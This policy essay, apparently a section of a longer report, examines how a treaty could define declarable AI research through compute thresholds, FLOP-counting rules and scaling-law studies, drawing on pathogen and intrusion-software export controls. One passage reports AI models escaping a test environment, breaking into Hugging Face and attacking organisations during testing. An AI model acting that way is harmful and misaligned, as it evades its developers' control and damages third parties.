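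The old list needed additions whenever a new pathogen mattered, while the current wording is so broad that new discoveries should rarely require changes to it. The US government could also replace its definition whenever it was unhappy with it, but a treaty body would need its members' agreement each time.

### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

European governments proposed the Wassenaar control after companies sold surveillance programs to states that used them against journalists and dissidents. The 2013 text defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software also had to either extract or modify data, or change the normal path of a running program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

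The states controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. They wanted to cover the vendor's control panel without criminalising travellers with infected laptops.

Security researchers objected that the definition also covered their everyday work. To show that a flaw is serious, they often write a short program, called an exploit, that gets past a phone's protections and runs a harmless command. Because the exploit defeats a countermeasure and changes the normal path of execution, it counts as intrusion software. An explanation of how to write it could count as controlled technology, and sending it to the phone's manufacturer abroad could require an export licence. Wassenaar's general rules exempt information in the public domain, so a researcher could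 publish the flaw where criminals could read it, but might need a licence to report it privately to the company that could fix it.

The European Union put the control into its law at the end of 2014. In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed a version that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. It received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, partly because its security staff work together across borders. The department withdrew the proposal that summer to rewrite it, and in 2016 the US government decided to renegotiate the international text.

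In December 2017 the member states made their main correction, exempting technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They defined both terms by who receives the information and why. A researcher may send details of a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, but selling the same details to a spyware company remains subject to control. The states also exempted ordinary software updates authorised by the system's owner, and replaced the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with the narrower phrase "command and control". They left the basic definition of intrusion software largely unchanged. The United States adopted the control in a rule that took effect in March 2022, and added further exceptions.

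The 2013 version had reasonable coverage, since it applied to commercial spyware. In 2016, Italy used its export powers to withdraw a broad licence from Hacking Team, one of the companies that had prompted the control. But the 2013 version failed badly on spillover. It also did poorly on getting the same answer from different readers, because officials thinking of the spyware trade and researchers reading the words literally reached opposite conclusions about the same exploit. The 2017 version improves on both counts, although an official now needs to know the purpose of an exchange. The definition has been fairly durable because it describes what software does rather than naming products, but the exemptions depend on how the security industry currently handles flaws.

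### Combining two conditions

The 2012 pathogen policy covers only projects that both involve a listed agent and have a listed effect. Together, these two simple conditions can cover far fewer projects than either would alone. Suppose that 5 per cent of 10,000 research projects meet each condition. If the conditions are unrelated, about 25 projects meet both. If the same projects always meet both, 500 are covered, and the second condition excludes no additional projects.

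The definition of intrusion software was closer to the bad case. It also had two parts, but almost any working exploit against a modern device meets both, because it has to get past a protection and change what a program does. The 2025 order had a different problem, because nearly every microbiology project met its agent condition.

An AI definition could easily repeat both mistakes. Making a pathogen more transmissible is an unusual aim in biology, but most machine-learning researchers are trying to make models perform better. The test of a web filter on two small models would meet an "increases capabilities" condition whether it was run at a frontier laboratory, a search company or a university. The definition would therefore have to rely almost entirely on the other condition to limit its scope, and AI has no equivalent of the 15 agents to list. A list of dangerous models would go out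 of date even faster than the nuclear equipment list, and it would never include the model that a laboratory is about to create. The usual substitute, an amount of computation, is easier to check than a claim about danger, but a small experiment may matter more than a large one.

### Exemptions for routine work

The original 2013 text of the Wassenaar control exempted debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, among other things, to protect ordinary work. It did not exempt the private exchange of information about flaws, which researchers noticed as soon as they compared the wording with their daily work. The US comment period exposed this problem before the rule could do any damage there, but it also led to a long delay. Negotiators of a treaty on AI research could find similar gaps by publishing a draft and asking laboratories to classify a sample of their real projects before any obligation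 began.

The replies would be harder to turn into exemptions. A report of a software flaw has a recognisable recipient and a different purpose from the sale of spyware. But a single training run may both make a model more useful to customers and advance the frontier. An exemption for "routine product improvement" could therefore exclude most of what the definition was meant to cover, and one for safety research would encourage laboratories to relabel any work that served both purposes as safety research.

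Independent researchers and small firms also objected to the Wassenaar text, so the drafters could compare their complaints with those of large companies. Few people outside the frontier AI laboratories know what routine work there looks like, and the laboratories have an interest in calling as much of their work routine as possible. The drafters of an AI treaty would need their own technical staff to check the laboratories' descriptions. They would also have to work faster than the Wassenaar states, which took four years, because AI developers could abandon a practice in that time and leave the exemption for it out of date.

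## Large-scale pretraining experiments

A very large pretraining run is the easiest kind of AI research for a treaty to define with a number. It occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so the developer has to reserve them well in advance. Before the run starts, the developer can also estimate its FLOP from the planned size of the model and its training text. Laws in the European Union, California and New York already rely on such estimates, as does one draft treaty. Their thresholds range from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and they don't all count the same operations.

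### Thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety and incident reports, with extra duties for the largest developers |
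| Draft treaty, any training | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Draft treaty, post-training | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibition |
| Draft treaty, any training | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |
| Draft treaty, hardware | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and a monitored site |

The EU notification is the closest equivalent to a declaration now in force. Once a company expects to pass 10^25 FLOP, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission, so the notice may be due before training begins. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company gives its estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the estimate.

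Under the guidelines, training compute of 10^23 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside the definition if it can only transcribe speech. The Commission preferred compute to parameter count because compute reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. One of its examples has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and put it above the threshold. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and it stays below. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission's working paper had suggested a threshold of 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that its smaller examples, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not the kind of model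 the Act was meant to cover.

California's 10^26 threshold counts both integer and floating-point operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that developers above the threshold must report on a new model before offering it to others and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law separately defines "large" developers as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*.

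New York legislators originally combined the same threshold with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026. The law now follows California's definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much lower limits. Its draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), aims to stop progress towards AI far smarter than people. Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, open its training data to supervised inspection and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. This amounts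 to a licence, but a declaration scheme could use the same threshold without these requirements.

### Sixteen chips for a week

The draft rates an H100 at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so its hardware limit and its training limits are easy to compare:

16 × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63.2 million seconds, or 2 years

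These times assume that every chip works at full speed. At the 15 to 35 per cent of peak that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, the week becomes about 3 to 7 weeks and the two years become about 6 to 13 years. Using 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, would roughly halve all of these times.

The hardware limit therefore supports the prohibition much better than the reporting rule. A group with 16 chips, just too few to require registration, can't realistically reach 10^24 FLOP, but it can pass 10^22 in under two months without outside monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. A laboratory that trained models on such a cluster all year would do enough computation for 7 to 17 reportable runs. A declaration threshold of 10^22 FLOP would therefore cover a good deal of academic work.

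The draft also requires states to register every larger cluster within 120 days, listing the location, type and number of its chips, and to update the register at least every 90 days. The register could supplement a research declaration but not replace it, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one.

### Counting the operations

Two laboratories can do the same work and report different totals. Suppose a laboratory develops one model and logs the work below (the quantities are hypothetical).

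| Work | FLOP | EU guidelines | California and New York | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining that produced the final parameters | 7.0 × 10^24 | Count | Count | Count |
| Part of the run abandoned when training became unstable | 0.8 × 10^24 | Unclear | Unclear | No rule |
| Unpublished synthetic text, including rejects | 1.5 × 10^24 | Count | Not mentioned | No rule |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^24 | Count | Count | Count separately |
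| Small runs to choose the recipe | 3.0 × 10^24 | Exclude | Not mentioned | Count each run separately |
| Safety evaluations | 0.2 × 10^24 | Exclude | Not mentioned | Exclude |

Under the EU guidelines, counting the abandoned part of the run raises the total from just below the notification threshold (9.5 × 10^24 FLOP) to just above it (1.03 × 10^25 FLOP). The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. When engineers return to an earlier saved copy of a model, they discard the parameter changes made since that copy, so a developer could honestly leave out the compute that produced them. The guidelines exclude failed experiments in generating synthetic data, but they don't mention a failure in the middle of the main run.

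A treaty about research should count failed large pretraining runs, because a laboratory can learn as much from them as from successful ones and they use the same chips.

The guidelines are more precise about synthetic data. If a laboratory generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. But it can exclude publicly accessible synthetic data, because nobody could reliably tell it apart from other public text. A laboratory just above the threshold could therefore get below it by publishing its synthetic data.

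The EU and California both add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer to the model's original compute total, so a model can cross a threshold long after pretraining ends. If a different company modifies the model, the EU treats that company as a provider only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. MIRI's draft classifies any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. Training an old model on another trillion tokens of ordinary text would therefore count as post-training, even though the computation is the same as in pretraining.

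The rules also differ on numerical precision, the number of bits a computer uses for each number. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Scher and colleagues use either the raw count or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If a 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, a 32-bit run of 6 × 10^21 operations counts as 1.2 × 10^22 under their draft and crosses the monitoring threshold. For 8-bit operations, the raw count is higher, so a developer can't halve its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

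Even under agreed rules, compute estimates can vary. The Commission lets a company either count six operations per parameter per token or multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. For one model that used 370,000 H100-hours, the Commission assumed 50 per cent utilisation and got 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. With Denain and Wu's range of 15 to 35 per cent, the answer would be 2.0 to 4.6 × 10^23. Developers can be more accurate because they know their own utilisation, but a ministry checking the figure from outside may not know it. The EU also allows an error of 30 per cent, so a company reporting 8 × 10^24 could be at 1.04 × 10^25.

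The hardest compute to count is that of related runs. If a laboratory trains 100 models with 9 × 10^21 FLOP each, it uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP in total, but no single run reaches the draft's monitoring threshold. The draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which a developer trains many versions of a model with different settings. An official could read this as combining the 100 runs, while the laboratory could argue that it trained 100 separate models. The EU guidelines exclude exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from the research. This exclusion makes sense for a law about the risks of finished models, but a treaty that copied it would leave out most of the research behind them.

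### The EU's exemption for research

Size alone can't show whether a pretraining run is research or product development, and the laboratory may change the run's purpose partway through. Unlike the nuclear definition, a pretraining clause can avoid relying on purpose by covering all runs above a certain size. The state can still report the intended use, as long as that doesn't determine whether the run must be declared.

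Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, tries to fit these provisions together by arguing that a company's own use of a model can bring the model under the Act unless its sole purpose is scientific research, while work before any use probably stays outside. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where he works, lists pretraining among the exempt activities in its summary of his argument. But the Commission told Tech Policy Press that a provider's duties begin when the large pretraining run starts (Soares, 2026,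 *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

These positions are compatible if the company plans to sell the model, since the Act can then impose duties during development. This is much less certain for a model the company intends to keep to itself. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. It is debatable whether that includes a model used only to help build its successor.

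The exemption became a practical problem in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Constantin (2026) reported from Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

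Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Office has the power to go further. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the EU AI Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the office won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that it is hard to interpret how the Act applies to unreleased models because it is product legislation built around putting things on the market.

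Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The official's argument may be enough to punish an escape, but it wouldn't work for declarations. A state has to decide whether to declare a run before anyone knows whether the model will escape, be sold or be deleted. A treaty could solve this by requiring states to declare runs regardless of their purpose and whether or not the developer releases the model.

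### Models above each threshold

Public counts are incomplete, and the best ones date from 2025, so current totals must be higher. MIRI put the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP at about 30, roughly two years after OpenAI released the first, GPT-4, in March 2023. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025.

Even individual models are hard to place above or below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5, combined with the same 15 to 35 per cent utilisation, imply about 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so only OpenAI can say whether the model crossed the threshold. At thresholds of 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, a full count of models would be nearly impossible because many are student projects, internal experiments or minor products that nobody announces.

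Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold every 17 to 20 months. The growth isn't steady, as GPT-5's smaller final run showed, but many smaller developers could soon reach a threshold that only the largest reach today.

### Why fixed numbers age

Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, so a fixed threshold misses models it was meant to catch. If that requirement halved every year, for example, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 3 × 10^23 in five years. As spending also grows, more routine models rise above the threshold, while some models with abilities that once seemed dangerous stay below it. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less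 than a third of the amount that triggers notification in the EU.

The usual reply is that officials can change the threshold. The European Commission can adjust the Act's thresholds through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. California has no such mechanism for small models. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the legislature's statement that models behind the frontier may one day need further legislation.

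The nuclear annexes went 25 years without an update, which is a reason not to rely on these amendment powers. Officials may pay closer attention to AI, but each change will be harder to agree on once it would disadvantage a government's own companies.

Another reply is to define the category by what a model can do. The EU does this in part. Its legal test for systemic risk is whether a model matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. A company can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The capability standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so nobody has to update it.

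Scher and colleagues would also prefer to regulate capabilities, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. Forecasts based on smaller runs help, but they predict some abilities better than others. The problem is less serious for a declaration than for a ban, because a state can add a model to its list after testing it. That would still be too late to give notice of the run, and states would have to agree on which tests to use. Capability criteria therefore work better for catching models with unexpected abilities than as the main definition.

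### An illustrative declaration clause

The following clause is the author's own illustration and doesn't come from any treaty or proposal.

> Each Party shall declare every pretraining run on its territory for which the developer expects to use more than 10^24 FLOP, if the model will be able to generate text or computer code. If a developer and its affiliates use more than 10^25 FLOP in a calendar year on smaller pretraining runs for such models, the Party shall declare the number of runs, their total compute and their main purposes in a single entry. Neither duty applies to models built only for transcription or another narrow task on a list that the treaty body publishes. Both duties apply to research, testing and product development, whether or not the developer intends to release the model. Each declaration of an individual run shall state the developer, location, dates, estimated FLOP,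 intended use, and any compute spent on generating training data, but need not contain code, data or parameters. The Party shall submit it before the run begins, or within 14 days of learning that the run will exceed the threshold. Developers shall calculate FLOP as six times active parameters times training tokens, and shall include failed runs and abandoned parts of runs. Successive pretraining runs that continue from the same parameters count as one run. The treaty body shall publish another formula for designs that this one does not fit. Both thresholds halve every two years unless the Parties agree on other figures.

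Two honest declarants should usually reach the same answer under this clause, because developers know how many parameters and tokens they use. The formula does not depend on utilisation or numerical precision. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the web-filter example, a laboratory and a start-up would both calculate 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and neither would declare the run individually. The annual total avoids disputes over which experiments belong together.

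Laboratories could still disagree about where pretraining ends. Late in development, some mix ordinary text with worked problems and sample answers, which one laboratory might count as pretraining and another as fine-tuning. The list of narrow tasks would also need worked examples like those the Commission and the IAEA provide.

The clause's *coverage* includes large experiments that fail and models that are never released. It would also have included DeepSeek-V3. The annual entry should cover the smaller experiments at serious frontier developers, since about 120 runs the size of the web-filter test would trigger it. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, 10^25 FLOP costs about $12 million to $56 million, while MiniMax, the smallest company they studied, spent $141 million on R&D compute in about a year.

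The annual entry would describe these experiments only in outline, and it would omit a clever idea tested by a small group. A developer could also shift spending from pretraining to synthetic data or post-training. The clause requires the entry for a large run to include the data cost, but doesn't count that cost towards the threshold. Excluding it makes the total easier to calculate but leaves a known gap. Post-training would need its own clause.

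*Spillover* should be low at first. A single run of 10^24 FLOP costs roughly $1.2 million to $5.6 million in chip time, and the university cluster with 16 H100s would need years to complete one. Most entries would come from AI companies and a few national laboratories. Weather models, chess programs and image classifiers would fall outside the definition because they don't generate text. A company training a large language model for its own customer service would have to report it even if the model was far from the frontier, but reporting one run would only require a short form.

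On *durability*, the threshold halves automatically, so if the treaty body deadlocks, the rule becomes stricter instead of obsolete. After ten years without a decision, the threshold for a single run would be about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the same university cluster could reach in just over three weeks at full speed. States would then have a strong reason to agree on a new threshold, since their own universities would have to file declarations. The formula is more fragile because it fits today's language models. If developers moved to a very different design, declarants would have no common way to count FLOP until the treaty body published a replacement.

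## Scaling-law studies

Under a clause like the one above, most small training runs would appear only in an annual total. Some matter more than their size suggests, because researchers use them to predict how a much larger model will perform. In a scaling-law study, a team trains a set of small models, fits a formula to their results and extrapolates to a run that is too expensive to repeat.

### Fitting the curve

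The best-known formula comes from Google DeepMind's Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as before. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never completely predictable. The term with N is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the term with D is the extra loss from training on too few tokens. Researchers adjust the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) until the formula matches the losses they measured.

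*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies these values to DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models and to a hypothetical third model. The compute figures assume the usual six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Loss from size | Loss from data | Predicted loss |
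|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Hypothetical | 46 billion | 910 billion | 2.5 × 10^23 | 0.094 | 0.088 | 2.00 |

Gopher had more parameters than it could use well with so little text. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and did better.

Many developers look only for the best split between parameters and data, without fitting the full formula. They fix a compute budget and train models of several sizes, giving each as many tokens as the budget allows. The loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest are trained on too little text. The developers find this low point for several budgets, draw a line through the points and extend it to larger budgets.

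*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's scaling runs for Llama 3 used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each, on models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. The final training run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest scaling run. Meta extrapolated from the scaling runs to a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, and it trained one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

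Under Denain and Wu's cost assumptions, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $12,000 to $56,000, and the run it helped to design costs about $46 million to $213 million. Each of the scaling runs was also at least a hundred times smaller than the pretraining clause's threshold for individual declaration.

### Why the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies disagreed

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), written mostly at OpenAI, was the first influential study of this kind for language models. The team trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. By this result, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. This advice helped determine the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

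Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that parameters and training tokens should each grow in proportion to compute raised to the power of about 0.5, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as many of each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0 per cent.

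Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came from the learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly each step of training changes the model. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with more than 900 runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They imitated the Kaplan set-up and got an exponent of 0.84 on one dataset, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before adjusting for batch size. Then they corrected one thing at a time:

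- Counting the computation in the model's last layer brought the exponent down to 0.71.
- Shortening the warm-up, the gentle start to training, brought it to 0.60. The original warm-up was so long that small models had barely finished it by the point where they should have stopped.
- Tuning the batch size and other settings for each model size brought it to 0.50.

Matching the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run, which was Hoffmann's explanation, made little difference.

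Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the discrepancy mainly to Kaplan's team leaving embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, out of the parameter count. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model but a big part of a tiny one. Pearce and Song trained five models of under 5 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), a single set of runs likewise gives 0.556 or 0.748 depending on how parameters are counted. The two explanations overlap, since both involve parts of the model that matter only at small scale, but Porian's also accounts for the warm-up and the tuning.

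### How measurement saved compute

The hypothetical model in the table has the same predicted loss as Gopher with half the compute. The saving comes from a better ratio of text to parameters and requires no new chips or architecture. It grows with scale because the two sets of advice differ more for larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the saving at 3.7-fold for the compute levels of 2023.

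A scientist could honestly describe the Chinchilla work as measuring how existing models behave. A treaty that exempted all "measurement" or "evaluation" would therefore have exempted a study that roughly doubled what a laboratory could get from its chips.

Some of these studies train no models. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 data points from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and found that the fitting software had stopped too early. As a result, one of the paper's three methods implied about 70 tokens per parameter, when the right answer was about 20. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed data from Meta's chart for Llama 3. They estimate that a biased fit led Meta to use too much text and too small a model, wasting 6.5 per cent of the training budget. That is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as all of DeepSeek-V3's training.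 The estimate rests on a refitted curve, and checking it directly would take another run of that size. If someone at Meta had found the error in time, an afternoon's work on a laptop could have saved over a million dollars of compute.

### The same method in other fields

Czech and colleagues list DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Amazon, the driverless-car company Waymo and the biology institute Arc among the users of the fixed-budget method. The fitting code needs little more than a table of model sizes, data quantities and losses, and it works the same way whether or not the tokens are words.

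Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, applied Chinchilla's formula, fitting procedure and method for estimating uncertainty to a model that classifies the debris of particle collisions, where the units of data are particles. They fitted the formula to 136 small runs and then trained five larger models, the biggest with 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. All five came within 1 per cent of the predicted loss. The best model for their data was more than a hundred times smaller than the rule of thumb for language would give.

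*TESSERA v2* (2026) trained 395 models of Earth observation data at nine compute budgets. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) applies the procedure to models that predict the next pixel of an image. In biology, *Data-optimal scaling of paired antibody language models* adapts it by fixing the amount of data instead of the compute, using fifteen models of 8 million to 650 million parameters. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) trained small models of patients' medical records in ten sizes and, as Meta did, used the results to decide how big its three large models should be.

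Work on language models also continues outside product teams. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) at Meta's research laboratory FAIR trained 134 models to improve the scaling-law formula.

| Study | Purpose | Largest run in the grid (FLOP) | Largest run trained to use or test the prediction (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Design a frontier model | 10^22 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
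| Videau and colleagues | Improve the formula | 9.9 × 10^20 | about 10^22 |
| Porian and colleagues | Explain a disagreement | 2.6 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^19 |
| *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* | Study another architecture | 10^19 | 10^20 |
| Uslu and colleagues | Plan a physics model | 3 × 10^18 | 3.4 × 10^20 |

The last column separates Llama 3 from the rest much more clearly than the method does.

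### Where to draw the line

A treaty could define scaling-law studies by method, as any study that trains models of several sizes and fits a curve to the results. Officials would rarely disagree about what that covers, but it would include work by physicists, antibody researchers and anyone following an online tutorial. Restricting the definition to models that generate text or code would exclude the other sciences but still cover every university replication, so the treaty would produce many declarations containing very little information.

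A threshold on the grid's total compute looks more promising. Each of Porian's main experiments took 1.5 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, while Meta's grid must have taken more than 10^22 FLOP, since its largest runs took that much each. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would separate the two. It would also cover Farseer, a published grid of language models, since the 302 runs that Videau and colleagues reused for their fits total 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

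The larger problem is that grids are coming to need less compute. Videau and colleagues kept only the edges of the Farseer grid that take little compute (small models with varying amounts of text, and models of varying size with little text). These runs needed 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the original. With their formula, the average error on much larger models was 1.5 per cent, against 2.3 per cent with the full grid. On their own grid, compute fell about fivefold and the error rose from 0.7 to 1.2 per cent. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) describes another way to reduce compute, in which software picks each new run based on earlier results. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling laws from small models unreliable, which gives developers a reason to keep some larger runs. Even so, a laboratory just above the threshold could probably get below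 it without losing much accuracy, and a study that reanalyses a chart would never reach it.

The remaining criterion is the size of the run being predicted. A study would be declarable, however small, if it served a pretraining run above the threshold. This is close to the IAEA's approach, in which a measurement of neutron cross-sections is declarable if it serves a reactor project. A study should count as serving a run only if it is done by the developer that is planning the run or has carried it out. That would exclude the study by Czech and colleagues, who extended their curves to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP but work at a non-profit foundation and a university and were examining a model that Meta had already released.

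### Evidence of the intended run

A fitted curve doesn't show what it was made for, because a team can use its constants with any compute budget. A laboratory that wanted to avoid declaring a study could therefore call it general research and leave the target budget out of its notes.

The large run leaves records, starting with the reservation of its chips. Because the run is so expensive, whoever chooses the number of parameters will also want to see a reason for the choice. Meta's published account gives the compute budget, the scaling curve and the predicted model size, and the model it trained is within 1 per cent of that size. An official could use such records to trace a large run back to the studies behind it, without asking what anyone intended when training the small models.

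Working backwards also makes omissions easier to notice. A developer can usually afford only one attempt at a run this large, so a declared run with no declared study behind it would be odd enough to ask about. The main weakness is that the evidence for such paper trails comes from companies that chose to publish their reasoning, DeepMind in 2022 and Meta in 2024. A more secretive company might keep worse records or spread the decision over many conversations.

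### A clause for predictive studies

The following wording, again only an illustration, would supplement the pretraining clause:

> A Party that individually declares a pretraining run shall also declare the predictive studies that informed the run's size, amount of data, data mixture or training settings. A predictive study fits a formula to the results of training runs of at least three sizes and uses it to estimate the result of a larger run. The duty covers studies that the developer or its affiliates conducted, commissioned or funded, including those that only reanalyse existing results, but not published work in which they had no part. The Party shall state each study's dates and location, the number of new runs, their total FLOP and the design choice the study informed. It may group studies that informed the same choice, and need not disclose losses, fitted constants or data. It shall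 submit this information with the declaration of the run. If a developer reserves hardware for such a run and then abandons the run, the Party shall declare the studies within 60 days.

Two honest declarants should give the same answer in clear cases. Meta would have declared its Llama 3 grid, and the physicists would declare nothing. A team that compares two web filters at two model sizes falls outside the definition because it does not fit a formula to three sizes. The word "informed" is the most likely to cause disagreement, because laboratories carry settings over from one model to the next. One laboratory might list a three-year-old study behind a default batch size, while another might forget that the study existed. The treaty body would have to publish examples and perhaps a cut-off date.

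For *coverage*, the clause includes the studies using little or no compute that any threshold on the grid would miss, but only once the developer has the results and is about to start the large run. It leaves out studies that never lead to a planned run, although their compute would still count towards the annual total. Its coverage also depends on the threshold chosen for the large run. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have missed the original Chinchilla study, because the model it led to took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, though negotiators in 2022 would presumably have chosen a lower number. Scaling curves for reinforcement learning would need to be tied to a different kind of run.

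*Spillover* is very low because anyone who has to file is already declaring a run that costs over a million dollars. A university group would be affected only if a developer paid for its study. Companies may still want to keep the design choice secret from rivals.

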